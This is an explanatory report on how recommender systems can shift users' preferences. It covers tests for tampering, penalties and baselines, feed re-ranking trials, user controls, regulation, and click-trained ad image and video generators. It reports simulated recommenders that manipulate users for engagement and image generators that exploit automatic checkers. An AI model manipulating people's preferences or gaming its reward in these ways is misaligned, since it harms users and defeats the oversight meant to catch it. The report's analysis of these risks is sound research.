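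Users may push back as well. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Leaving out the influence of friends, the opinion after a click is

α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × opinion in the item

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, an original opinion of 0 and recommendations that are always 1, the opinion of someone who clicks everything settles at 0.29. The opinion of someone who stops clicking drifts back towards 0. The model isn't based on data from people, but it raises the practical problem that someone who stops clicking would look in a log as if they had lost interest, when they were actually resisting the influence.

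### Looking for tampering in a real recommender

Experiments have shown that recommenders can influence people. But tampering that looks deliberate, where a system gives up clicks now to make its users more responsive later, has appeared mainly in simulations whose designers made it possible.

The evidence from real services is indirect. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts by hand, which suggests that their recommenders may have learned to exploit such content. But exploiting it only requires looking one step ahead, and the need to demote these posts could also reflect what people choose to post and read. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over the years for people to change their preferences. The measured barrier rose among the users studied, but book ratings are a biased fraction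 of the data that Amazon's system uses, and without random assignment the trend could have other causes.

A company could run a more direct test:

1. Train two policies on the same logs, one that gets credit for later clicks and one that counts only the next click.
2. Assign users to the policies at random for several months.
3. Before and after, show everyone the same varied set of items in random order, and record both what they click and what they say they want.
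4. Check whether the long-horizon policy shifted preferences further, and whether it first showed those users items that it expected them to ignore.

The second half of step 4 matters because a long-horizon policy could shift preferences more simply because it is better at finding things people like. Sacrificing engagement early on would be more suspicious, but a recommender also shows unpromising items to learn about a new user. The company should therefore compare users whose tastes are easy to move with users whose tastes are not. A policy that is only exploring would not be expected to treat the two groups differently, whereas the tampering policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation did not tamper with the centrist user's preferences.

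Carroll and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer for such tests, since companies would be damaged by publishing proof of their own manipulation. Outsiders can re-rank a feed with a browser extension, but they cannot retrain the policy that generates it.

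## Limiting a recommender's influence on its users

Every feed changes its users' preferences at least slightly. A company that wants to limit its recommender's influence therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable and what baseline to compare them with, whether it changes the system's training, re-ranks the feed or gives users more control. Legislators who want to regulate that influence have to make the same decisions.

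### Penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting the changes before launch and training the recommender to avoid those that look unsafe:

1. From logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose, train a model that estimates a user's current preferences and predicts the next choice.
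2. Let the new recommender show lists to simulated users. The model makes each choice, adds it to the user's history and updates its estimate of the user's preferences.
3. Compare the predicted preferences with those that the same users would have under a baseline the designers consider safe.
4. Train the recommender on simulated users, giving less credit for items that suit users only because the users have changed.

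The model represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x, and the item's value to the user is x · u. Ordinary long-term training maximises this value using the preferences that users have at the time. The penalised version judges each chosen item by three sets of preferences:

x · u_now + x · u_start + x · u_random

Here u_now is what the user wants at that point, u_start is what they wanted at the start, and u_random is what they would want at that point if the recommendations had been random. The three terms can have different weights, but they had equal weights in the experiments.

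Suppose months of recommendations have turned a football fan into a follower of celebrity gossip. A gossip video might score 3 by the fan's current preferences, −1 by the original ones and 0 by the preferences the fan would have developed with a random feed, for a total of 2. A football video that scores 1, 2 and 2 totals 5, so it ranks higher.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start with preferences near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users' preferences towards one of these points. Users contribute to this shift by adapting their preferences to what they expect the feed to offer. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

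| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term training got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty prevented this. The penalised policies were trained on the total, so some of their improvement in it is built in. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that few companies would accept.

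A real company could not observe its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained policies on the model's simulated users, the penalised policy had a true total of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model estimated 15.15 and 7.17. These estimates ranked the two policies correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalised policy, which was manipulative, was more than twice its true total. A company that approved any policy with a high enough estimate could therefore approve manipulative ones.

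The simulation was also favourable to the method. The researchers designed it to reward manipulation, and they assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which may not be evident from a log of clicks.

### Removing the reward for changing users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave change itself unpenalised and remove the reward that a system gains through it. Their objective scores an action as if the user's preferences had developed under some default action instead:

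ordinary score = reward(action, preferences after the action)

path-specific score = reward(action, preferences after the default action)

An example shows how a path-specific agent differs from an ordinary one. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent does take the short route, because it can respond to changes that it has no reason to cause.

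The same calculation removes the incentive to prime the user in the earlier example of ten recommendations, where familiar items brought 5 expected clicks and a plan that primed the user first brought 6.2. If an unprimed user would click the later items only 20% of the time, the priming plan's path-specific score is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the familiar items score higher. However, a plan that recommends three dry introductory lectures before an absorbing course would lose in the same way.

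Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, where selection among parallel learners had made users' interests drift faster. Users' interests changed less than with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost as high. The calculation added less than 15% to training time. The researchers had allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty, so it could still build loyalty by serving them well.

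The simulated users' interests still drifted, even with random recommendations, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, at least for opinions on current issues.

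Measuring a path-specific effect over several steps is also difficult in practice, because it requires observing how people behave after seeing an item without having been changed by it. This is impossible with real users, so a company would have to simulate them, and the errors in its user model would carry over into the measurement.

### Shorter horizons

Training a recommender only on the next click is simpler than long-term training because it needs no model of users. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, next-click training shifted users' preferences in the same direction as long-term training but less far, and engagement was 24% lower. Long-term training with a penalty kept users' preferences much closer to where they started than either method did.

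A short horizon can also fail to remove the incentive to influence users, as the earlier simulations showed, and it gives up delayed rewards that are good for users, such as a better music session. It therefore makes the most sense for subjects where shifting users' views would do the most damage, such as politics, and less sense for lessons or music.

### Which baseline, and who chooses it

Each remedy accepts certain changes in users without further question:

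| Baseline | Change it accepts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | None | Discourages learning; preserves the effects of earlier recommendations |
| A random feed | Whatever a random selection would cause | Depends on what people upload |
| A trusted feed, such as newest-first | Whatever that feed would cause | Depends on whom the user already follows |
| None, with next-click training | Whatever the most clickable items cause | Nobody has judged whether this is safe |

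Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare how users change under a recommender with how they would choose to develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. They use a random feed as a practical approximation, but it isn't neutral. If gossip makes up 60% of uploads, it makes up 60% of a random feed. In their simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from long-term training.

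The starting point isn't neutral for someone who has used a service for years, either. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led some users to follow more conservative activists. A baseline drawn from those users' current preferences or the accounts they follow would treat the algorithm's past influence as their own preferences.

In both papers, the system's designers choose the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless ones. This is cautious, but some users want their preferences to change, such as people trying to learn Spanish or lose interest in gambling. A service could ask users which changes they want and exempt those from the penalty, though neither paper tests this. It could also report the shift against several baselines. A recommender that looks bad against all of them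 needs investigating, but a bad result against only one may mean that baseline was a poor choice.

### Re-ranking to reduce hostility

A platform can also re-rank a trained system's output without changing the system. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on Facebook, Reddit and X. The team randomly assigned US users to one of the five rankings or to a control group, and a browser extension altered their feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

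| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
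| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on public issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, on topics that suited the user | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with an average reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

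The evidence for even this small effect is moderate. The polarisation result passes the usual 5% significance threshold, but the team tested ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and the new rankings affected none of them, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey. But the earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The new rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

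The effect on engagement depended on the platform. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement. The result on X supports this, but Facebook might consider its loss important. For someone who spends half an hour a day there, 22 seconds is 1.2% of that time, and Kuaishou's engineers consider a change of 0.1% worthwhile.

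Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of that effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had done too little testing with users beforehand, or that news about the other side is dispiriting. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant loss in user experience, so it looks the most promising of the five, although the data cannot reliably separate one ranking from another.

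The team expects that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and because writers had no reason to change what they posted. Both points are reasonable, but a score for "bridging" is a proxy, so writers could also learn to produce whatever the classifier counts as compassionate.

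These rankings are themselves designed to change people's attitudes. Academic judges picked three of them through a competition, and the core team chose the other two. The participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, but a platform's ordinary users would not have.

### Limiting the most extreme posters

In another randomised trial, researchers led by William Brady reduced the reach of the people who post the most extreme material. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which ran for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The team built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms, and assigned 2,000 users to them. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked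 very frequent posters and toxic posts lower and constructive discussion higher.

A few frequent posters can write a large share of a group's posts. If 3 people in a group of 100 each write 30 posts a day and the rest write one each, those 3 people write 48% of the posts. Counting at most three posts a day from each person lowers their share to 8%.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed and gave users a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did.

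Because this feed changed several things at once, the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from limiting frequent posters. The trial also lasted only eight weeks and took place on Bluesky, whose users lean left. What people posted, liked or shared did not differ significantly between the feeds. The strongest evidence is about what people see and what they believe about each other. The result also suggests that the newest-first feed, which needs no judgement about what counts as extreme, already avoids much of the problem.

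### Approval across groups

A platform can promote posts that people from opposing groups approve of, which lets it avoid judging the content. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans like one post, while 40% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans like another. With equal numbers in each party, the first post has the higher average (42.5% against 37.5%). If the platform instead ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' figures, the second post is well ahead, with 35% against 5%.

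X uses a version of this idea to decide which Community Notes to display, which are corrections that users attach to posts. Leaving out a term for how generous each rater is, the algorithm fits

rating = h + f × s

where s is the rater's position on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, f is how much the note appeals to one end of that scale, and h is the support that remains. X displays notes with a high h. Suppose a partisan note gets 1 from everybody at s = +1 and 0 from everybody at s = −1, while a second note gets 0.8 from both. The partisan note has h = 0.5 and the other has h = 0.8. This holds even if 90% of the raters are at +1, when the partisan note would have the higher average rating, 0.9. One side cannot win just by turning up in greater numbers.

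Stray and colleagues tested the idea on feeds with a ranking called Diverse Approval. A language model, rather than real Republicans and Democrats, judged whether the average member of each party would find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The fall in polarisation was not significant, and Diverse Approval was the only one of the five rankings that reduced time spent on X. A version based on people's actual reactions might do better or worse.

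The method requires dividing users into groups, and its results depend on how they are divided. A ranking that balances two large parties can bury a small minority's complaint if neither party cares about it. The method also favours positions the groups already share, which makes their existing agreement the baseline.

### Putting users in control

Giving users the controls seems to settle the question of who decides. In Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users of X adjusted sliders for the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study the site's feed. Each slider runs from −1 to 1. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the post's rank depends on

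score = Σ (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

If a user sets "caring" to 1 and "wealth" to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets a total of 4 − 1 = 3. For someone with the opposite settings, the same post would get −3 and rank at the bottom.

The team tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked by values. In a first experiment, 141 people compared X's ordering of their feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% for caring but 47%, no better than chance, for avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one.

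The 47 people who could move all the sliders usually chose settings that resembled the values they had reported in a questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39. The new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's. Any two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random shuffling.

This is good evidence that sliders can change a feed in the direction users intend. It doesn't show that users were happier with the feed or would keep adjusting it for months. Some users found 19 sliders overwhelming, while others resented having too few. The sliders also worked only on about 210 posts X had already selected, so they could not recover anything X had left out.

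Large platforms offer simpler controls over topics. TikTok has sliders for seeing more or less of a subject, and in December 2025 Instagram began showing users the topics it had inferred for their video feed and letting them change the list. Such controls don't always do much. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, studied YouTube with more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group, and pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

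Companies publish little about how many people use these controls. About a quarter of the active X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were already using the chronological feed, but people who join a study of feeds may be unusually interested in them. *Duty of choice* (First Principles Policy, 2026) quotes the critic Sinclair Davidson, who writes that Australia's communications minister concedes most users will stay with the algorithm. If so, the default feed matters more than the options, because it still influences everyone who never opens the settings.

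Controls also take a user's current preferences as the baseline. If a feed has drawn someone into an interest, they may use the sliders to ask for more of it.

### Europe's rules on recommenders

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Ranking posts by their total clicks would satisfy this requirement, so Article 38 restricts personalisation more than it restricts engagement ranking.

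Articles 34 and 35 also require the same services to assess at least once a year whether their systems, including recommenders, contribute to harms such as damage to elections or to people's mental well-being, and to take steps to reduce those harms. A preference shift could fall under these articles if it contributes to one of the harms. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

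In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta under the Act to let Facebook and Instagram users choose a feed without profiling and to preserve their choice when they reopen the app. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing its personalised recommender, autoplay and endless scrolling.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the EU's most direct rule on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system only if all of the following hold:

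- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Act's recitals, the company need not have intended the harm. That matters for a recommender, which might learn a harmful strategy without anyone planning it. But a regulator would still have to prove the technique, its effect on decisions and the harm. Making someone fonder of cooking videos would not meet the harm requirement, and a slow change in political opinion would be hard to fit to the other two. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

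### Australia's new law

Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 passed on 25 November 2026. In September, the government had outlined the choice of feed in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, under which platforms would have to ask new and existing users whether they want personalised recommendations or posts from accounts they follow, and respect the answer.

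According to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), many apps already have a separate tab for followed accounts but can still open on their recommendations every time. The Australian measure would let users choose which feed opens by default. That choice would determine which accounts supply the posts, but not their order or what data the service collects.

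Nothing has changed for users yet. The government announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, and the minister still has to make the rules that specify which services must offer the choice and how. The wider duty requires companies to address foreseeable risks of serious harm and, for users under 18, harmful design features. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

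*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that a deal with the Greens secured the bill's passage. The law also aims to let people sue a platform whose design or operation has harmed them. Their lawsuits could uncover evidence that a regulator would not have sought, but a claimant would have to link a particular harm to the feed. The opposition argued that the penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech.

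Limits may also be hard to enforce. Australia barred under-16s from many social media platforms in December 2025. Three months later, 81% of children were still using at least one restricted platform, down from 86%, according to *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* (Bradbury, 2026).

### Lawsuits in the United States

American lawsuits over addictive design have had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for publishing what their users post. In November 2023 the federal judge overseeing a large group of these cases ruled that Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive use, but she let other claims proceed, including some about weak parental controls. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over the design of their apps.

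In August 2026 Meta reached a multi-billion-dollar settlement with US states. As Bradbury reports, it agreed to let teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised. Like the lawsuits, the settlement mainly concerns young people's compulsive use, and it gives adults no similar right.

None of these rules treats a preference shift as a harm in itself. A regulator who wanted to act on such a shift would first have to choose a baseline to measure it against, as the designers of a penalty do.

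| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Risks it reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Feeds that users don't want; wider harms, through risk assessments | Engagement ranking stays legal |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Preference shifts without such harm |
| Australian duty of care | Passed; feed rules still to come | Feeds that users don't want; serious harm; harmful design for under-18s | The order of posts; gradual shifts in adults |
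| US lawsuits and Meta's settlement | Settlement agreed in August 2026 | Compulsive use by young people | Adults' feeds; preference shifts |

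## Generating images from clicks and viewing data

A recommender can only show items that already exist. An image generator trained on the same click data can make new ones with higher predicted click rates. Suppose a shop has three photographs of a lamp, with predicted click rates of 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.6%. A recommender can do no better than 1.6%, but a generator can keep changing the picture to raise the prediction. It might reach 2.2% with an image that makes the lamp look twice its real size.

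Companies have published the most about this in advertising, where they already measure clicks. Some systems combine existing material instead of generating new images. In *Generative Modeling with Multi-Instance Reward Learning for E-commerce Creative Optimization*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used click rewards to choose combinations of titles, images and highlights for JD.com. Other teams at JD trained systems that generate the image itself.

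### Training a generator to make usable advertisements

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*, started with a photograph of a product on a transparent background. Stable Diffusion painted a scene around it from a text prompt, and at each denoising step the program put the product back:

new picture = (1 − M) × generated picture + M × product photograph

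M is 1 inside the product's outline and 0 outside it. The generator therefore can't restyle the product, but the scene can still mislead a shopper. Annotators with advertising experience sorted 1,058,230 generated images into usable ones and four kinds of failure:

- The product floats or sits in an impossible position.
- Its size is wrong for the scene, such as a massage chair smaller than a cabinet.
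- It is hard to make out against the background.
- The background seems to extend it, for example by adding legs or a pedestal.

The team trained a checker on these labels. In a test on 1,000 images, 86% of those it passed were usable. JD can use the checker to reject images and try again, but repeated attempts are slow, so Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator using the checker's gradient, much as ReFL does with a reward model.

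With no restraint, the generator reached a pass rate of 99.8%, but its backgrounds had collapsed into near-identical, simple scenes. Some of the collapsed images contained strange textures, which the team compared to adversarial attacks. A KL penalty limited the damage but also held back the improvement. The team instead penalised changes in the prompt's influence:

g = noise predicted with the prompt − noise predicted without it

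penalty = distance between g in the new model and g in the original

Suppose the words "snowy mountain" lower the predicted noise at one point from 0.5 to 0.2, so g is −0.3. If fine-tuning changes those two predictions to 0.4 and 0.1, g is still −0.3 and the penalty is zero. The picture can therefore change without penalty as long as the prompt has the same effect.

| Fine-tuning | Passed by the checker | Passed by human inspectors |
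|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| DPO | 57.3% | 71.8% |
| ReFL | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| Checker's gradient with the new penalty | 85.5% | 86.3% |

The pass rate rose by 29 percentage points when judged by the checker and by 16 when judged by the inspectors, so the gain was real but the checker overstated it. Rewarding general beauty can make an advertisement worse. Training on ImageReward alone lowered the checker's pass rate to 31.5%, because elaborate backgrounds hid the products.

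Du and colleagues report that JD's generated images raised the click rate by 2.2% in a one-week live test with over 60 million showings. The test used the images in their dataset, which the generator made before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning affected clicks.

### Training on predicted clicks

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the click-through rate the main goal. This is the share of showings that lead to a click. Their method has five steps:

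1. Take a month of logs covering 3.4 million images of a million products, and pair up images of the same product that had different click rates. This gave 1.15 million training pairs.
2. Train a vision-language model to predict which image in a pair had the higher rate.
3. Have a second model write two background descriptions for a product, and have Stable Diffusion paint both.
4. Use the click predictor to choose between the two images.
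5. Train the writing model with DPO to prefer the winning description.

The predictor was right on 58.6% of test pairs, against 50% for guessing. Random noise in the labels probably explains some of its errors. Images in the test pairs could have as few as 1,000 showings each, and their click rates could differ by as little as 5% in relative terms. If two images have true click rates of 1.46% and 1.53%, typical of JD's later tests, the better one will get more clicks over 1,000 showings each only about 56% of the time, leaving out ties. Images in the training pairs needed only 50 showings, too few to expect even one click, although such random errors largely cancel out over a million pairs.

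Click training also made the backgrounds less suited to the products. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a sporty scene might attract clicks for running shoes, but the generator then puts it behind cosmetics too. Advertising professionals judged that product and background matched in 84% of images before training and 60% after five rounds of ordinary DPO.

To prevent this, the team added training pairs with the same description but different product information. The model learns to give the description a higher probability for the right product than for a partly hidden product or one with another product's text. With these pairs, the match rate after five rounds was 80%.

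In a one-week live test across 44 product categories, the full method raised clicks by 7.4% over the same system before click training, and ordinary DPO raised them by 5.7%. Professionals had first screened the images for mismatches, so the test measures click training under human supervision and can't show whether the rejected images would have drawn more clicks. In a separate live test that measured the benefit to the shop more directly, adding the generated images to those already in use raised clicks by 2%.

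### Advertisements for groups and individuals

An image that gets the most clicks overall may not suit everyone. In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the people who had viewed each JD product into at most five groups and generated a different image for each group. In a one-week test on 10,000 products, the click rate was 1.46% before preference training, 1.51% with the 2025 method and 1.54% with group images. Group images therefore got eight more clicks per 10,000 showings than images made before preference training.

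The user profiles behind the groups have 20 attributes, including users' age, gender, children's ages, sensitivity to promotions and whether they tend to buy on impulse. Lu and colleagues say they anonymised the data and did not use sensitive attributes as explicit inputs to the generator. But a generator given a summary of a group could still learn what makes impulsive buyers click. Nobody has tested whether this one did, or whether those buyers regretted their purchases.

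Personalising images for individuals is harder. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng et al., 2026) trained a generator on the click histories of 1.1 million JD users, then compared its output for 500 users with advertisements they had clicked. Background similarity, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.617 without any history to 0.634 with the full method. The text improved much more, from 0.225 to 0.435 on a measure of shared wording. These offline tests show how well the system imitates advertisements users have already clicked, but not whether it would attract new clicks.

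### Video advertisements on TikTok

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, extended click training to video in 2026. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model chooses how to advertise a product and writes detailed instructions, which a video generator and editing tools carry out. The model can choose to imitate the storylines of successful advertisements.

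To keep the ranking from biasing the click data, the team made 12 videos for each product and showed them at random until each had been shown at least 1,000 times. The most and least clicked videos formed a preference pair. A reward model trained on about a million such pairs picked the more clicked video 60.9% of the time.

Bu and colleagues recognised that a video can attract clicks through clickbait or despite visual glitches, so they trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality. Three annotators compared each pair of videos, and the team kept only the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. This model matched the annotators' choices 69.5% of the time but picked the more clicked video only 53.3% of the time. Human judgements of quality were therefore a poor predictor of clicks, perhaps because most of the videos were already good enough.

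The final reward for a video is

0.6 × click score + 0.4 × quality score

with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A misleading video with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 gets 0.68 and loses to an honest one with 0.7 and 0.9, which gets 0.78. If the misleading video's quality score rises to 0.6, its total is 0.84 and it wins. Unlike a veto, this formula lets enough extra clicks make up for a known fault.

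| Reward in the last stage of training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

The wins in the table are against the same system before preference training. Training on clicks alone did not reduce quality here, whereas the match rate fell at JD. But the same two reward models were used to train and grade the system, so the table may overstate the gains.

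In live tests, preference training raised the click rate by 2.7% and the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted, by 2.6%. This is some evidence against pure clickbait, because people who feel tricked should buy less often. It doesn't rule out a picture that exaggerates the product convincingly. Consider two invented advertisements, each shown 10,000 times:

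| | Clicks | Sales | Returns | Sales kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate picture | 150 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Exaggerated picture | 200 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

The exaggerated picture has higher click and conversion rates, but fewer customers keep what they bought. The live results from JD and TikTok don't include returns or complaints, and a company that wants to detect misleading pictures should track both.

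### Vibes and Sora

In September 2025, Meta became one of two companies to open a feed made entirely of generated video that month. It added the feed, Vibes, to its Meta AI app and said it would become more personalised over time. Users could make videos or remix those they saw. Meta did not say what the ranking was designed to maximise. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI-made content would give Meta's recommenders another huge body of material to draw on. Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot.

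OpenAI was more specific about its Sora app in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). It said that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and had designed the app to encourage creation over consumption. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. Users could give the recommender instructions in ordinary language, and the app would periodically ask about their well-being. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that most users should feel after six months that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would close it if it could not meet that standard.

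These were better goals than watch time, but the chance that a video inspires another is still a proxy. A shocking video that thousands of people copy would score well.

OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, reportedly because it used so much computing power, not because it had failed Altman's test. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, gives this reason, although the headline links the closure to Altman's own trouble with TikTok. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes a cull of "side projects" that needed many servers. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating in October to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether Sora's controls worked.

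It is less clear how Vibes has fared, but Meta has continued to build feeds of AI-made content. In its Pocket app, people describe a small game, AI builds it, and others find it in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket became available across the United States in August (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

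Neither Meta nor OpenAI has said that it trained its video generator on what viewers watched. On Vibes and Sora, users decided what to make, and the recommender selected which of the resulting videos to show. Remixing could still lead users to make more of what the recommender ranked highly, since they can see which videos succeed and copy them.

### How the two risks combine

Reward hacking and preference shifts could reinforce each other in a system that both makes and ranks its content. Researchers have measured only some of the steps:

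| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on predicted clicks raises real clicks | Measured in live tests at JD and TikTok |
| Click training can make pictures suit the product less | Measured by human judges at JD |
| A generator can learn to exploit an automatic checker | Observed at JD, with a checker of usability and not of clicks |
| Real clicks reinforce tricks that work on people | Inference |
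| Generated feeds are more tempting than feeds of human-made items | Inference |
| Generators learn to change what viewers want | Inference |

Direct feedback corrects a predictor's mistakes, but it doesn't remove pictures that succeed by misleading people. If a company retrains its predictor on new clicks, a strange texture that people ignore should lose its high score, but a picture that exaggerates a product's size will keep its score if people click it. A recommender has the same weakness, but it can promote only the misleading pictures that someone has uploaded, while a generator can use the same trick in every picture it makes.

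The inference about temptation is less certain. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a service could not go far past the point where value to users peaks if its creators made few items with a strong impulsive pull. A generator trained on viewing time might supply more of these items. It might also make items that gradually lead a viewer from one interest to another, whereas the simulated recommenders that primed their users needed suitable items to exist already. No published experiment has tested either possibility.

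This risk has limits. Sora's closure shows that computing costs can restrict the supply of generated video, and today's click predictors are only slightly better than chance at comparing two advertisements. A larger supply could also help users, depending on what the generator is rewarded for. For example, a feed that ranks by what people say they want may run short of civil posts from the other political side, and a generator could help fill that gap.

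An experiment could test the last two inferences by randomly assigning people to one of three feeds for several months: human-made videos, videos from a generator that has never trained on viewing data, or videos from the same generator after training on that data. All three feeds would need to use the same recommender. Comparing the two generated feeds would isolate the effect of training on viewing data. The researchers would need to measure regret and preference shifts as well as viewing time.
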